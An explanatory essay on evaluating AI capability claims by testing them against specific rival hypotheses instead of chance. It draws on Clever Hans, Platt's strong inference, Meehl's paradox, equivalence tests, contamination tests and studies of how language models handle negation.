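# Testing AI capability claims against a specific rival hypothesis

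## What a test against a null leaves undecided

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task, and it often includes how the system does it. For example, someone might claim that a language model works out the answers to arithmetic problems instead of recalling them from its training text. Evaluators mostly check such claims by comparing the system's score with the score that guessing would produce, or with another system's score. They can also test a claim against a rival hypothesis, a competing explanation that somebody could hold and that predicts a different result in at least one test. Psychologists who study animals and infants have long tested claims against rival hypotheses, and a famous early case is the horse Clever Hans.

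By 1904 Hans, a horse in Berlin, was tapping out answers to sums, naming days of the week and spelling words, and he was usually right. A horse can tap any number of times, so luck would seldom give the correct number, and nobody needed statistics to see that Hans did better than luck. People disagreed about why. His owner and teacher, a Mr. von Osten, thought Hans could reason. Others suggested the questioner's tone of voice, smell, hypnotic suggestion, or the "N-rays" that some physicists of the day believed the brain gave off. In *Clever Hans*, his book on the investigation, Oskar Pfungst complains that each person thought only their own explanation was correct and could convince nobody else.

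Pfungst, a psychologist, had people ask the horse Hans questions they didn't know the answers to. Before giving any results, he explained that correct answers would mean Hans could think, as von Osten claimed, and that failure would mean Hans depended on some signal from the questioner or the surroundings. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody knew the total. They then repeated each sum with the total known. Hans got 3 of 31 right the first way and 29 of 31 the second. With numerals on cards, he was right in 8% of 49 trials when nobody could see the card and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or confusion could not explain the failures.

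The hypotheses that Clever Hans calculates and that he reads the questioner both predict success when the questioner knows the answer. A thousand successful trials of this kind would have given an audience more evidence against luck, but no help in choosing between the two hypotheses.

Pfungst could conclude from the failures that Hans needed a signal, but not which one, so he blocked the horse's view of the questioner. In large blinders Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. Von Osten counted those trials as "not seen". Counted that way, Hans was right about 53% of the time without a view of the questioner, and seemed to need no visual signal.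 The prediction that a horse who reads people will fail in blinders depends on the blinders working. This is an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further assumption needed to get from a hypothesis to a predicted result. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Without knowing it, questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number.

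The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retold the story in her 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She calls designing controls for alternative strategies perhaps the most important principle of evaluation, and one that AI evaluators largely ignore. Her second case is a 2007 study which found that babies reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill and avoided one that had pushed it down. The researchers had already checked some simpler explanations, but in 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, and only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies' preference appeared to follow it, and when both scenes had a bounce, the babies split evenly. The original study's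 first author disputed this with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant difference between the helper and the hinderer. A test against the null is therefore still needed, because asking why babies prefer the helper is of little use unless they do prefer it.

### The same ambiguity in a language model

In an invented example, a model answers 40 word problems, each with four options. The testers took the problems from published sources and changed the numbers, so the published answers are now wrong. One hypothesis, that the model computes its answers but makes some slips, predicts 80% correct. The rival hypothesis is that it recalls the published answers. Those answers would mislead it on many items but might still help it rule out an implausible option or two, so this hypothesis predicts 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

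Researchers use a significance test to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, which is that performance is at chance or that there is no effect or no difference. In this case, the null is that the model guesses. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, many researchers reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05.

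| Hypothesis | Predicted accuracy | Expected score out of 40 | p-value of that score against guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses (null) | 25% | 10 | 0.56 |
| It recalls published answers | 40% | 16 | 0.026 |
| It computes | 80% | 32 | less than one in a trillion |

The model's expected score beats chance whether it computes or only recalls. If it only recalls, a test with so few items would reject the null at the 0.05 level in a little over half of all repetitions. Adding items makes that rejection more likely, and with 200 problems it would happen more than 99 times in 100.

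A score of 32 settles the choice between an explanation that predicts 32 and one that predicts 16, but only for a reader who has both predictions written down, and most published tests against chance include neither. A tiny p-value also doesn't guarantee a clear choice. A score of 24 has a p-value of about three in a million, yet it lies exactly halfway between the two predictions.

The null hypothesis, that the model guesses, fixes its accuracy at 25%. The usual alternative, that the model does better than guessing, is a composite hypothesis, one that leaves some values unspecified. It covers every accuracy from just over 25% to 100%, whether the model computes its answers or recalls them. Rejecting the null gives reason to believe that the model does better than guessing, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is or how it reaches its answers.

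"The model computes and will get 80% right" is a sharp hypothesis, meaning one precise enough to rule out particular results. At best, a sharp hypothesis gives a probability to each possible result, as this one does for every score from 0 to 40 if the items are independent. Statisticians use "sharp" more narrowly, for a hypothesis that fixes a quantity at a single point, which is often the null itself: accuracy is exactly 25%, or the difference between two models is exactly zero. A statistician would not call "between 75% and 85%" sharp, but it is sharp in the wider sense because it rules out most of the scores the model could get, whereas a claim that accuracy will be "above chance" rules out very little.

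The example also depends on the distinction between performance, which is the score on these 40 items under these conditions, and capability, which is what the model can do across the whole kind of task. "It computes" is a further claim, about the process that produces the answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators often present benchmark results as direct measurements of capability, when they are inferences that presuppose some theory of what capability is. *Rigor in AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that researchers treat the step from a finding to a claim about the system as self-evident. People made that step when they credited Clever Hans with arithmetic because of his superb performance. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a test of reasoning should separate inference that stays valid on new kinds of structure from the completion of patterns seen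 in training, which a comparison with 25% cannot do.

### Chamberlin and Platt

The advice to work with several explanations at once is older than Pfungst's experiments. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin presented it to a society of naturalists in 1889, and *Science* printed his paper, *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the next year. Chamberlin argued that an investigator with only one explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. He notices the facts that suit it, neglects those that don't, and ends with what Chamberlin called a ruling theory. Treating the explanation as a working hypothesis helps somewhat, but a working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling theory. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation side by side, so that the investigator has no favourite and each explanation suggests tests that the others would not.

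Chamberlin held that more than one hypothesis could be partly right. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which some geologists attributed to old river valleys, others to scouring by glaciers and others to sagging of the earth's crust. He thought that all three had contributed and that the task was to find out how much each had done. Similarly, a model might compute some answers and recall others, and the task would then be to find out how much it does of each.

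John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, took up Chamberlin's idea and made a procedure of it. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, tells scientists to follow these steps explicitly, on every problem:

1. Write down alternative hypotheses.
2. Find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude, as far as possible, at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clean result.
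4. Return to the first step and divide whatever survived into finer hypotheses.

Platt numbered the last step 1′ because it starts the cycle again. He compared the process to climbing a tree, with the result of each experiment deciding which branch to take. In one of his examples, chemists asked whether the bonds in benzene's ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. Attaching two substituents to the ring should give five different compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are equivalent. There are three, so the bonds are equivalent. Pfungst had worked the same way sixty years earlier. He asked whether Hans needed a signal, then whether it reached him during the question or during the tapping, then which sense received it, and then which movement it was.

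As a quick everyday check, Platt also suggested asking what experiment could disprove a given theory and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. He wanted hypotheses "sharp enough to be capable of disproof", using "sharp" in its wider sense. An evaluator who has only compared a model with chance can answer the second question only with the hypothesis that the model is guessing, which quite possibly nobody held.

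Platt was more confident in his method than his evidence justified. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that he never showed that the successful sciences used it more than others did. He also thought that a disproof is strongest when it needs no measurement, but tests of AI models seldom provide one of that kind. A model that computes its answers can do badly on a set of items by chance, and a model that recalls them can do well, so a score usually makes a hypothesis less credible without excluding it. Choosing between hypotheses at each of Platt's forks therefore becomes a statistical problem. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) connect Chamberlin's older idea of multiple working hypotheses to the debate between scientists who test null hypotheses and those who compare several statistical models of the same data.

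### Current practice in AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks do not test their results against a null. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, 29 experts read and coded 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models. These were selected from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reported difference between two models could be due to chance, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) says.

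The review also covers whether benchmark authors say what their scores are evidence of. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, for concepts such as harmlessness on which researchers disagree. About 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

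Newer papers may do better on the statistics. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 in which one language model grades the output of others, and found that about 46% of the eligible ones reported uncertainty and about 20% reported replication. The figures of 16% and 46% don't establish a rise, since the audit drew on a different kind of paper and used a model to do the coding. Authors also face some pressure to report uncertainty. The checklist printed in *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for clinical speech AI, includes a question about whether the paper gives error bars or other information about statistical significance. In response, the paper reports resampling the test items many times to see how far the scores moved.

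Error bars of this sort help to show whether a score would hold up on another draw of similar items, but not whether a model is recalling answers from its training. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators reported standard deviations over repeated runs, and Bean and colleagues regard it as a generally valid test of school mathematics. Yet when other researchers wrote a fresh set of similar questions, models scored significantly lower on it. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions in training, and think that it probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years. Repeated runs could hardly have revealed it, since a model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it every time.

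## Arguments for and against testing against a null

Critics of null hypothesis tests have three main complaints: tests with large samples reject almost any null, better experiments make it easier for a poor theory to pass, and rejecting a null doesn't favour one explanation of an effect over another. Most of these critics had psychology in mind. Evaluators of AI systems face the same problems, though they can sometimes avoid them more easily.

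### Large samples reject almost any exact null

Machine-learning researchers comparing two models usually test the null hypothesis that the models are exactly equal in accuracy, as Hermann, Hu and Mozer teach in their 2024 NeurIPS tutorial, *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*. The argument against this null is that two different models almost never have exactly the same accuracy, and a test with enough data will detect any difference, however small. An evaluator could therefore have predicted the rejection before running the test, and learns from it mainly that the sample was large.

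Suppose two models each attempt a task 100,000 times, in independent runs, and succeed 50% and 51% of the time. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if the testers repeated the experiment, is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000), or 0.22 percentage points. The observed difference is about 4.5 times that (z ≈ 4.5), which gives a p-value of about eight in a million. With 1,000 runs each, the same one-point difference would have a z of 0.45 and a p-value of 0.65.

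Much the same is true of large sets of real data. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) describes data on 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. He and a colleague found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs of variables. Psychologists call this tendency of everything to correlate with everything else the "crud factor". Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, write that large data sets have made the concept more relevant than ever, and that researchers often cite it as a reason to discount tiny but statistically significant effects.

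The argument against testing against a null is weaker when data are scarce, as they often are in AI research. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred or a few thousand items, and running a model again on the same items doesn't show how it would do on new ones. A comparison with the null can still show that a claim lacks support. Hermann and colleagues show a results table from an unsubmitted 2023 paper that compared four methods, two of them the authors' own. When they tested all six pairs, they found no significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.11.

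Some exact nulls are true. If testers place the correct option at random among four positions, and the model has no information about which option is correct, its expected accuracy is exactly 25%. A test at the 0.05 level will reject that null no more than about 5% of the time, however many items the testers add.

### Nulls that people believe

It also matters whether anybody holds the null. Developers may claim, for example, that a benchmark's test set was not in their model's training data. Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this claim into an exact null. Their test relies on the fact that many benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other, while a model that trained on the file may have learned which item comes after which. The basic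 test works like this:

1. Join the items into one long text in their published order, and record the probability that the model assigns to that text.
2. Shuffle the items, record the probability of the new text, and repeat this many times.
3. Find where the published order ranks among the shuffled ones.

If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles. It would beat 99 random shuffles only one time in 100, so the p-value for that result is 0.01. Because very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, Oren and colleagues also divide the file into pieces, compare the published order with the average shuffle within each piece, and test whether the published order has an advantage across the pieces. They report that the method can detect contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and with test sets of only 1,000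 items.

More data doesn't cause false alarms here, because the null is exactly true of a model that never saw the file. A rejection also has few possible explanations. Apart from contamination, the main one is that the order of the benchmark's items wasn't arbitrary, perhaps because its creators sorted them by topic. A failure to reject is less informative, since the model may have seen the items in a different order or in paraphrase. The test also doesn't measure how much contamination raised the model's score.

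Developers also make claims that are close to a null but not exact. For example, a developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run might say that the small version is as good as the original. That claim allows for a small difference in accuracy, so a test of exact equality is a poor test of it.

### Testing for a difference that matters

In an equivalence test, the tester first decides the smallest difference that matters, say two percentage points. The null is now that the models differ by at least that much. The tester runs one test to reject a lead of two points or more for the first model, and another to reject the same lead for the second. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the tester concludes that the models are equivalent for practical purposes. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and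 +2.

Here are the results for two models with accuracies near 50% and an observed difference of one point:

| Runs per model | p-value against exactly no difference | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Equivalent within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 0.000008 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

With 1,000 runs, an ordinary test finds no significant difference between the models, but this doesn't show that they are equally good. Given the confidence interval, one could easily be four points better. With 100,000 runs, the test finds a significant difference, but it is too small to matter in practice.

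Benavoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, propose a Bayesian method for comparing classifiers. They treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and call this range the region of practical equivalence. Given the data, their method reports the probability that the first classifier is better by more than this margin, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the second is better by more than this margin. In the example with 100,000 runs, if the analyst starts with no preference among the possible differences, the method would give about 50% to equivalence and 50% to the better-scoring model being better in practice, because the observed difference lies exactly on the boundary of the region.

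The result depends on the margin. The models count as equivalent with a margin of two points and as different with a margin of half a point, so a tester who picks the margin after seeing the data can get either answer. The right margin also depends on how the model will be used. One point may not matter to somebody choosing a writing assistant, but in a system that reads a million medical scans it means 10,000 more errors. Hermann and colleagues ask researchers to name the smallest effect of scientific interest in advance to choose a sample size, and an evaluator could use the same number as the margin.

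### Meehl's paradox

Meehl thought that null testing had a deeper fault than its sensitivity to large samples. His argument has four premises:

1. A theory in psychology usually predicts only the direction of a difference, for instance that one group will score higher than another.
2. The true difference is hardly ever exactly zero, so it nearly always has a direction.
3. A theory with no merit at all will name the right direction about half the time.
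4. The more precise an experiment is, the more surely it detects whatever difference exists.

As experiments improve, therefore, a worthless theory's chance of passing rises towards one half. Meehl compares passing such a test to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. He says improvement has the opposite effect in physics, where a theory usually predicts a value. That value serves as the null, so a significant result counts against the theory. Better instruments narrow the range of results consistent with the theory, and a worthless theory's chance of passing falls towards zero. Meehl (1990) restated the contrast as one between strong theories, which predict numbers, and weak theories, which predict only a direction or an association.

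An invented example shows how large the effect could be for AI models. One worthless theory predicts that model A will beat model B. Both models have accuracies near 50%, and the true difference between them is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Another worthless theory predicts that a model's accuracy is exactly 80%, when it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. At a significance level of 0.05, the first theory passes if A scores significantly higher than B, and the second passes if the measured accuracy does not differ significantly from 80%.

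| Runs per model | Chance that "A beats B" passes | Chance that "exactly 80%" passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 22% |
| 400 | 17% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 36% | 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 45% | 0.8% |

With 40 runs, the directional prediction is actually the harder one to pass. Meehl's paradox takes hold only as the test becomes more precise.

A better design can also increase precision without extra data. Hermann and colleagues give an example with five scores for each of two models, averaging 51 and 41. The p-value is 0.53 if the tester treats the scores as unrelated. It falls to 0.003 if each pair of scores comes from matched conditions, such as the same split of the data, and the tester compares them pair by pair. Pairing is good practice, but it also makes the test easier to pass for any theory that predicted only that the first model would do better.

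One reply is that several correct directional predictions can together be stronger evidence than one. If a theory makes ten independent predictions, the probability that all of them are correct by luck is about one in a thousand. But this calculation is valid only if the researcher also reports the failures, and Meehl complained that psychologists tend to explain failures away by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

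Another reply is that researchers may not be able to make precise predictions. Meehl accepted that psychologists could not simply produce theories that predict exact values, and that forcing them to would be unrealistic. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026). He thinks strong, physics-like models of people are gross oversimplifications. He would rather have researchers build the best model they can, use it until the data show where it fails, and then improve it.

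A precise theory can also be rejected too easily. If a model's true accuracy is 81%, a test with 40,000 runs will usually reject a prediction of exactly 80%, with a z of about 5, even though it was nearly right. A precise prediction therefore needs a margin, just as a claim of equality does. With a margin, AI evaluators can often follow the physicists' method, because they can run a model many times under controlled conditions and compare the results with the predicted number. Toby Ord follows this method when he uses a precise model of how AI agents fail on long tasks as his null, as a later section explains.

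### What a rejected null supports

The remaining complaint is about the logic of the test. *What Follows from all that Data?* (Hosni and Landes, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. Researchers observe some data. If the null were true, data at least as improbable as these would be very improbable. So either something very improbable has happened or the null is false. Researchers assume that very improbable things don't happen, so they reject the null.

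A test against a null involves no other hypothesis, so rejecting the null counts as a success for every theory that predicted an effect. Meehl observed that psychologists nevertheless tend to feel about 99.9% sure of their own theory after a result with p < .001, though none of them would defend that inference if asked.

Leaving out the alternatives can even make it a mistake to reject the null. Hosni and Landes retell a standard example about Harold, a member of the US Congress. Only US citizens can serve in Congress, so Harold must be a citizen. Yet fewer than two citizens in a million are members, so his membership looks like overwhelming evidence against the null that he is a citizen. Rejecting the null would be wrong because his membership would be impossible under the alternative, that he is not a citizen.

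Defenders of significance tests can reply that a tester can test a more interesting hypothesis than chance. Suppose the model in the earlier example gets 20 of the 40 word problems right. Recall of the published answers predicts 16 right. The p-value is 0.0006 against guessing and 0.13 against recall, so the tester can reject guessing but not recall. With a score of 22 or more, the tester could reject recall at the 0.05 level, and a model that computes its answers would score that high more than 999 times in 1,000. Both tests use the same mathematics, but only the test against recall bears on whether the model recalls its answers, and the tester can run it only after somebody has worked out what recall predicts.

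### Error control

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends significance tests because they control error rates. They limit how often researchers reject a true hypothesis and give them a good chance of rejecting a false one. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, her account of a 2025 talk, she argues that critics have blamed the tests for a fault in how researchers use them. She says the real problem is selection, where researchers try many analyses, or keep collecting data until something is significant, and report only the success. She adds that Bayesian alternatives don't guard against this. The section on weighing results covers the separate dispute over whether the decision to stop early should affect the evidence.

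Selecting among several comparisons quickly raises the chance of a false alarm. Four methods make six pairs, and Hermann and colleagues calculate that testing all six at the 0.05 level gives about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when the methods are equally good. A simple correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, which here means rejecting the null only when the p-value is below about 0.008.

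Mayo finds the same problem in audits of AI systems. A company whose system has labelled somebody "high risk" can search through many personal characteristics until one correlates with the decision, and then present it as the explanation. An auditor can try different definitions of fairness until one makes a system look fair or unfair. Mayo's general principle is that a claim is unwarranted if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws.

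After Mayo's talk, the philosopher Ben Jantzen asked whether AI leaderboards break this principle, because entrants who submit many times can raise their scores on the public test data without improving on new data. She answered that competitions limit submissions and keep some test data hidden. The computer scientist Ben Recht said that such overfitting seldom shows up in practice, although his own analysis suggests it should. Mayo then noticed that in one paper, Recht and his co-authors had tested the null that entrants' accuracies on the public and hidden data were identical, and had often found low p-values. She suggested that the differences might be small. An equivalence test with a stated margin could settle that, unlike a test of exact equality.

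Mayo's principle gives little support for comparing a model only with chance. A model could score above chance on a set of word problems by recalling the answers, so by her standard the score doesn't warrant the claim that the model computes them. She defends the practice of limiting errors, which a tester can do just as well when the hypothesis under test is a rival explanation.

### Rivals labelled as nulls

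Testing a rival hypothesis carries its own risk if researchers call it the null and then give it the benefit of the doubt. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, call such a hypothesis a pseudo-null. One of their cases concerns why chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor cannot see. Most comparative psychologists think the chimpanzee keeps track of what the competitor sees, an ability they call mindreading. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues think chimpanzees only read behaviour, following a rule about observable things, such as that a competitor will defend food when nothing blocks the line from its eyes to the food.

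Povinelli and his colleagues call behaviour-reading the null because they consider it simpler. They hold that there is no evidence for mindreading in animals until someone refutes behaviour-reading, and that until then researchers should accept behaviour-reading as the best explanation.

Bausman and Halina object that researchers have reasons to presume a statistical null that don't apply to behaviour-reading. In a chimpanzee experiment, the statistical null is that uncontrolled factors, such as the order of trials or the placing of the food, account for the result. Everyone agrees that these factors are present, and researchers can estimate their effect from the variation within each condition. When researchers can't reject the null, they usually say only that they failed to find an effect. Physicists announced the Higgs boson after calculating that known background processes would produce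 such a pattern about once in 3.5 million times. If they had failed to rule out the background as the explanation, they would have reported a lack of evidence for the boson, not a discovery about the background.

Behaviour-reading is a disputed claim about what causes the chimpanzee's success, and its supporters count it as evidence for the claim when a test fails to reject it. According to Bausman and Halina, it also makes no prediction about the data an experiment will produce. Its supporters usually wait for a positive result and then propose a rule that would have produced it. Appealing to simplicity doesn't help much either, because people mean different things by "simplicity". For example, ecology's "neutral theory", which its supporters also call a null, explains how common different species are without using any differences between them. It is simpler in that it leaves out a cause,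 but it has three adjustable numbers, while one competing model has two.

A claim about a language model can get the same unearned protection. In the word-problem example, a score of 32 is strong evidence against recall. If supporters of recall replied, without evidence, that the model must have seen the altered problems too, they would be treating recall as a pseudo-null. It would be just as unjustified to assume that a model reasons until somebody proves otherwise.

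Mikhalevich's *Experiment and Animal Minds* (2014) argues that comparative psychologists systematically underrate animals, and that philosophers have concentrated on only one cause. Researchers typically allow a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the null and a risk of 20% or more of wrongly keeping it, which favours whichever hypothesis is the null. Mikhalevich says the choice of null matters too. To remove this bias, the published version of the paper recommends choosing the hypothesis with the best evidence as the null, instead of the simplest one. Bausman and Halina propose that scientists stop calling such hypotheses nulls and treat them on a par with their rivals. Dacey's *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* (2018) describes the central tension in the debate as the choice between selecting a default case by case and giving up defaults altogether.

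Parity seems the better rule for deciding which explanation is right, but Mikhalevich's proposal, unlike parity, provides a way to guard more strictly against the worse mistake. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of testing one hypothesis against another, compared the problem to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and said the answer depends on the consequences of each error. An evaluator who wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent has such a reason to be stricter about one error, and can state it openly without pretending that one hypothesis is simpler.

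### Choosing which theories to test

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, thinks the argument over statistical methods mostly misses the point. He imagines researchers who drop anvils on 50 glass cups and feathers on another 50, then reject the null that anvils and feathers are equally likely to break a cup. Nobody believed the null, so nobody learns anything, and a Bayesian analysis would be just as uninteresting. Trott says many experiments, including some of his own, have a milder form of this fault. The researchers look for a result their theory predicts, and the null is only the denial of that theory, a position nobody holds. Since they have a lot of freedom in how they design the experiment, it isn't very surprising when they find one set of conditions that gives the predicted result.

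Trott is right about the choice between explanations, since no method of analysis can make up for a rival explanation that the researchers never considered. He is less convincing if he means his point to cover every complaint about nulls, because the analysis can matter even when the question is sound. If two evaluators ask whether a compressed model is as good as the original, one can get a misleading answer from a test of exact equality while the other gets a useful answer from an equivalence test.

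Trott's remedy is to look for an experiment in which a theory that people hold predicts no difference, so that rejecting the null counts against that theory. He thinks it is better still to find an experiment in which competing theories predict different results, as Platt recommended, so that any outcome is informative. He admits that this is hard. Many theories exist only in words, and it can be difficult to tell whether two of them disagree about any experiment. To compare them, researchers have to add assumptions, which supporters of either theory may reject.

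## Turning a capability claim into a prediction that a rival contradicts

The claim "the model understands negation" leaves open which results would count against it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, write that a science expresses its theories as testable hypotheses. They add that generative AI has so many uses that evaluators often end up with vague targets, such as "general intelligence". Negation is a narrower target, and researchers have spent years studying how language models handle it, so it is a convenient example.

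### From the claim to two predictions

A tester can get from a vague claim to a usable test in five steps:

1. State the claim, including the kind of task.
2. State the best rival explanation, in a form that a critic of the claim would accept as their own.
3. List the auxiliary assumptions.
4. Work out what each hypothesis predicts for the same items.
5. Record, before running the test, which results would count against which hypothesis.

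A model can handle negation in one kind of task and fail in another. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on reasoning from general rules that have exceptions. Models with overall scores above 90% mostly handled negation well, but GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three kinds of inference that involve it. A more usable version of the claim is that when somebody adds "not" to a question the model can answer, the model gives an answer that the new question allows. The claim covers only questions the model can answer so that ignorance of geography doesn't count as a failure to understand "not".

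An obvious rival hypothesis is that the model ignores "not" and answers the question as if the word weren't there. Researchers once had good reason to believe this. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that early models trained to fill in missing words often completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". Few critics would say the same of a current model, because newer experiments have made the claim hard to defend, so the tester has to ask what critics think now.

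One auxiliary assumption here is that the model takes the question literally. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a typo. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, point out that "Is it not probable that…?" can sound as if the questioner expects a yes, so they also ask "Is it false that…?", which doesn't invite either answer. A model that says yes to the first wording may have understood it as many people would. Another assumption is that the scoring accepts every correct alternative. Testers who list such assumptions in advance can check some of them separately, for instance by asking the model to restate the question, and will find it harder to use them as excuses later.

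Working out both predictions can show that a test is useless before anybody runs it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) discusses the claim that language models have human-like personalities because their average scores on personality questionnaires are close to people's. These questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If half of the items are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything averages 3, and so does a model that answers 1 to everything. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66. A model with a human-like personality and a model that repeats a single answer would therefore get similar averages. Their answers to individual items would differ, since a model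 that always answers 5 would agree that it is both talkative and quiet.

For the last step, testers of the negation claim might write down which results would count against each hypothesis. The claim would lose support if the model repeats the plain answer on more than half of the questions, and the rival hypothesis, that the model ignores "not", would lose support if it does so on fewer than a fifth. A result in between would count against both hypotheses as stated.

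### Five forms of prediction

Predictions differ in how many results they rule out. Predicting only the direction of an effect usually rules out the fewest, followed in order by predicting an ordering of conditions, a pattern of errors, the shape of a curve, and a probability for every item.

For negation, a directional prediction is that adding "not" will shift the model's preference towards the answer that is correct for the negated prompt. If the model ignores "not", there should be no consistent shift. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". They compared how strongly each model favoured one answer over another. The preference shifted in the predicted direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, which is a good reason to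 reject the idea that these models ignore "not".

But the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with more than 90% of the plain ones. A model can assign "frog" a lower probability after "not an amphibian" and still rate it as more likely than "mammal". Confusion might also explain the shift. The models strongly favoured the right answer on the plain prompts, so anything that confused them would probably weaken that preference. Zhou and colleagues checked that the shift wasn't an artifact of randomness. To test for confusion specifically, one could add a harmless word, such as "usually", and see whether the preference shifts as much.

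An ordering covers several conditions at once. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow. Each question came in a plain form, such as "Is it true that…?", and in a negated form, such as "Is it false that…?". Three hypotheses predict different shares of "yes" answers:

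| Hypothesis | Follows, "true?" | Follows, "false?" | Doesn't follow, "true?" | Doesn't follow, "false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model handles negation | High | Low | Low | High |
| It ignores the negation | High | High | Low | Low |
| It leans towards "yes" whatever the question | High | High | High | High |

A theory with no merit has a one in six chance of putting three conditions in the right order, and a one in 24 chance with four. Hasan and colleagues summarise each model by its "competence floor", the lower of its accuracy on items where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on items where "no" is correct. A model that always answers yes has a floor of zero, even if most of the correct answers are yes. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random answering, and most of the others leaned towards one answer. Most of the models were open-weight, with a few closed ones for reference,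 so the proportion may not hold for the strongest systems. Rewording the same negation, for example as "not correct" instead of "incorrect", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

Two hypotheses can also predict the same accuracy but different mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then added a negation. The models repeated their original answer on 37% to 71% of the questions they had answered correctly without the negation. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city, 87% to 98% of the time.

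Yoon and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model suppresses the plain answer and promotes a favourite answer of the same type, such as "Paris". Research suggests that people first retrieve the plain answer and then use it to decide what to exclude. If models did the same, they should make about as many mistakes whether or not the plain answer is also their favourite. If they rely on favourites, they should make more mistakes when the two are the same, as in a question about France, and they did. However, Yoon and colleagues report this pattern before they develop the explanation, so new questions would test it better.

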